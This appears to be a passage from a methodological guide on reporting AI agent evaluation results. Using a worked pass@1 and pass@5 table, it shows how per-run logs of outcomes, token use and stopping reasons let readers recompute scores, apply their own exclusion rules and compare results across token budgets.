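The developer could add much more information with a log that has one row per run. Each row needs a code for the task, whether the run succeeded, how many tokens it used and why it stopped. The code can be a random number, so readers never see what the task was. They can group the rows by task and count the successes:

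| Number of tasks | Successes in ten runs | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 5 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 15 | 2 | 20% | 77.8% |
| 13 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| All 50 | 200 in total | 40% | 67.3% |

The pass@5 column comes from the group-counting formula given earlier. A reader who knew only that pass@1 was 40% could not narrow pass@5 beyond a range of 40% to 92%.

Readers can use the stopping reasons to apply a different rule for excluding runs. Suppose two of the eight failures on one of those tasks were crashes. If a reader drops them, the task has two successes in eight runs, and its pass@5 rises to 89.3%.

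Knowing why runs stopped also helps explain the zero scores. If the agent was still working when it reached the limit in 117 of the 130 runs on the 13 unsolved tasks, those failures are weak evidence that the model can't solve the tasks.

The number of tokens each successful run used gives the success curve up to the limit, because each of these runs stops at its first correct flag and so uses only the tokens it needed. Suppose that, of 500 runs, 90 had succeeded by 1 million tokens, 150 by 2.5 million and 200 by 5 million. The success rates at those limits are 18%, 30% and 40%. Someone who tested another model on the same tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens can compare its score with the 30%, provided that knowing the limit wouldn't have changed how either agent worked. The last doubling of the budget added 10 percentage points, so the curve was still rising when the evaluator stopped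 the runs.
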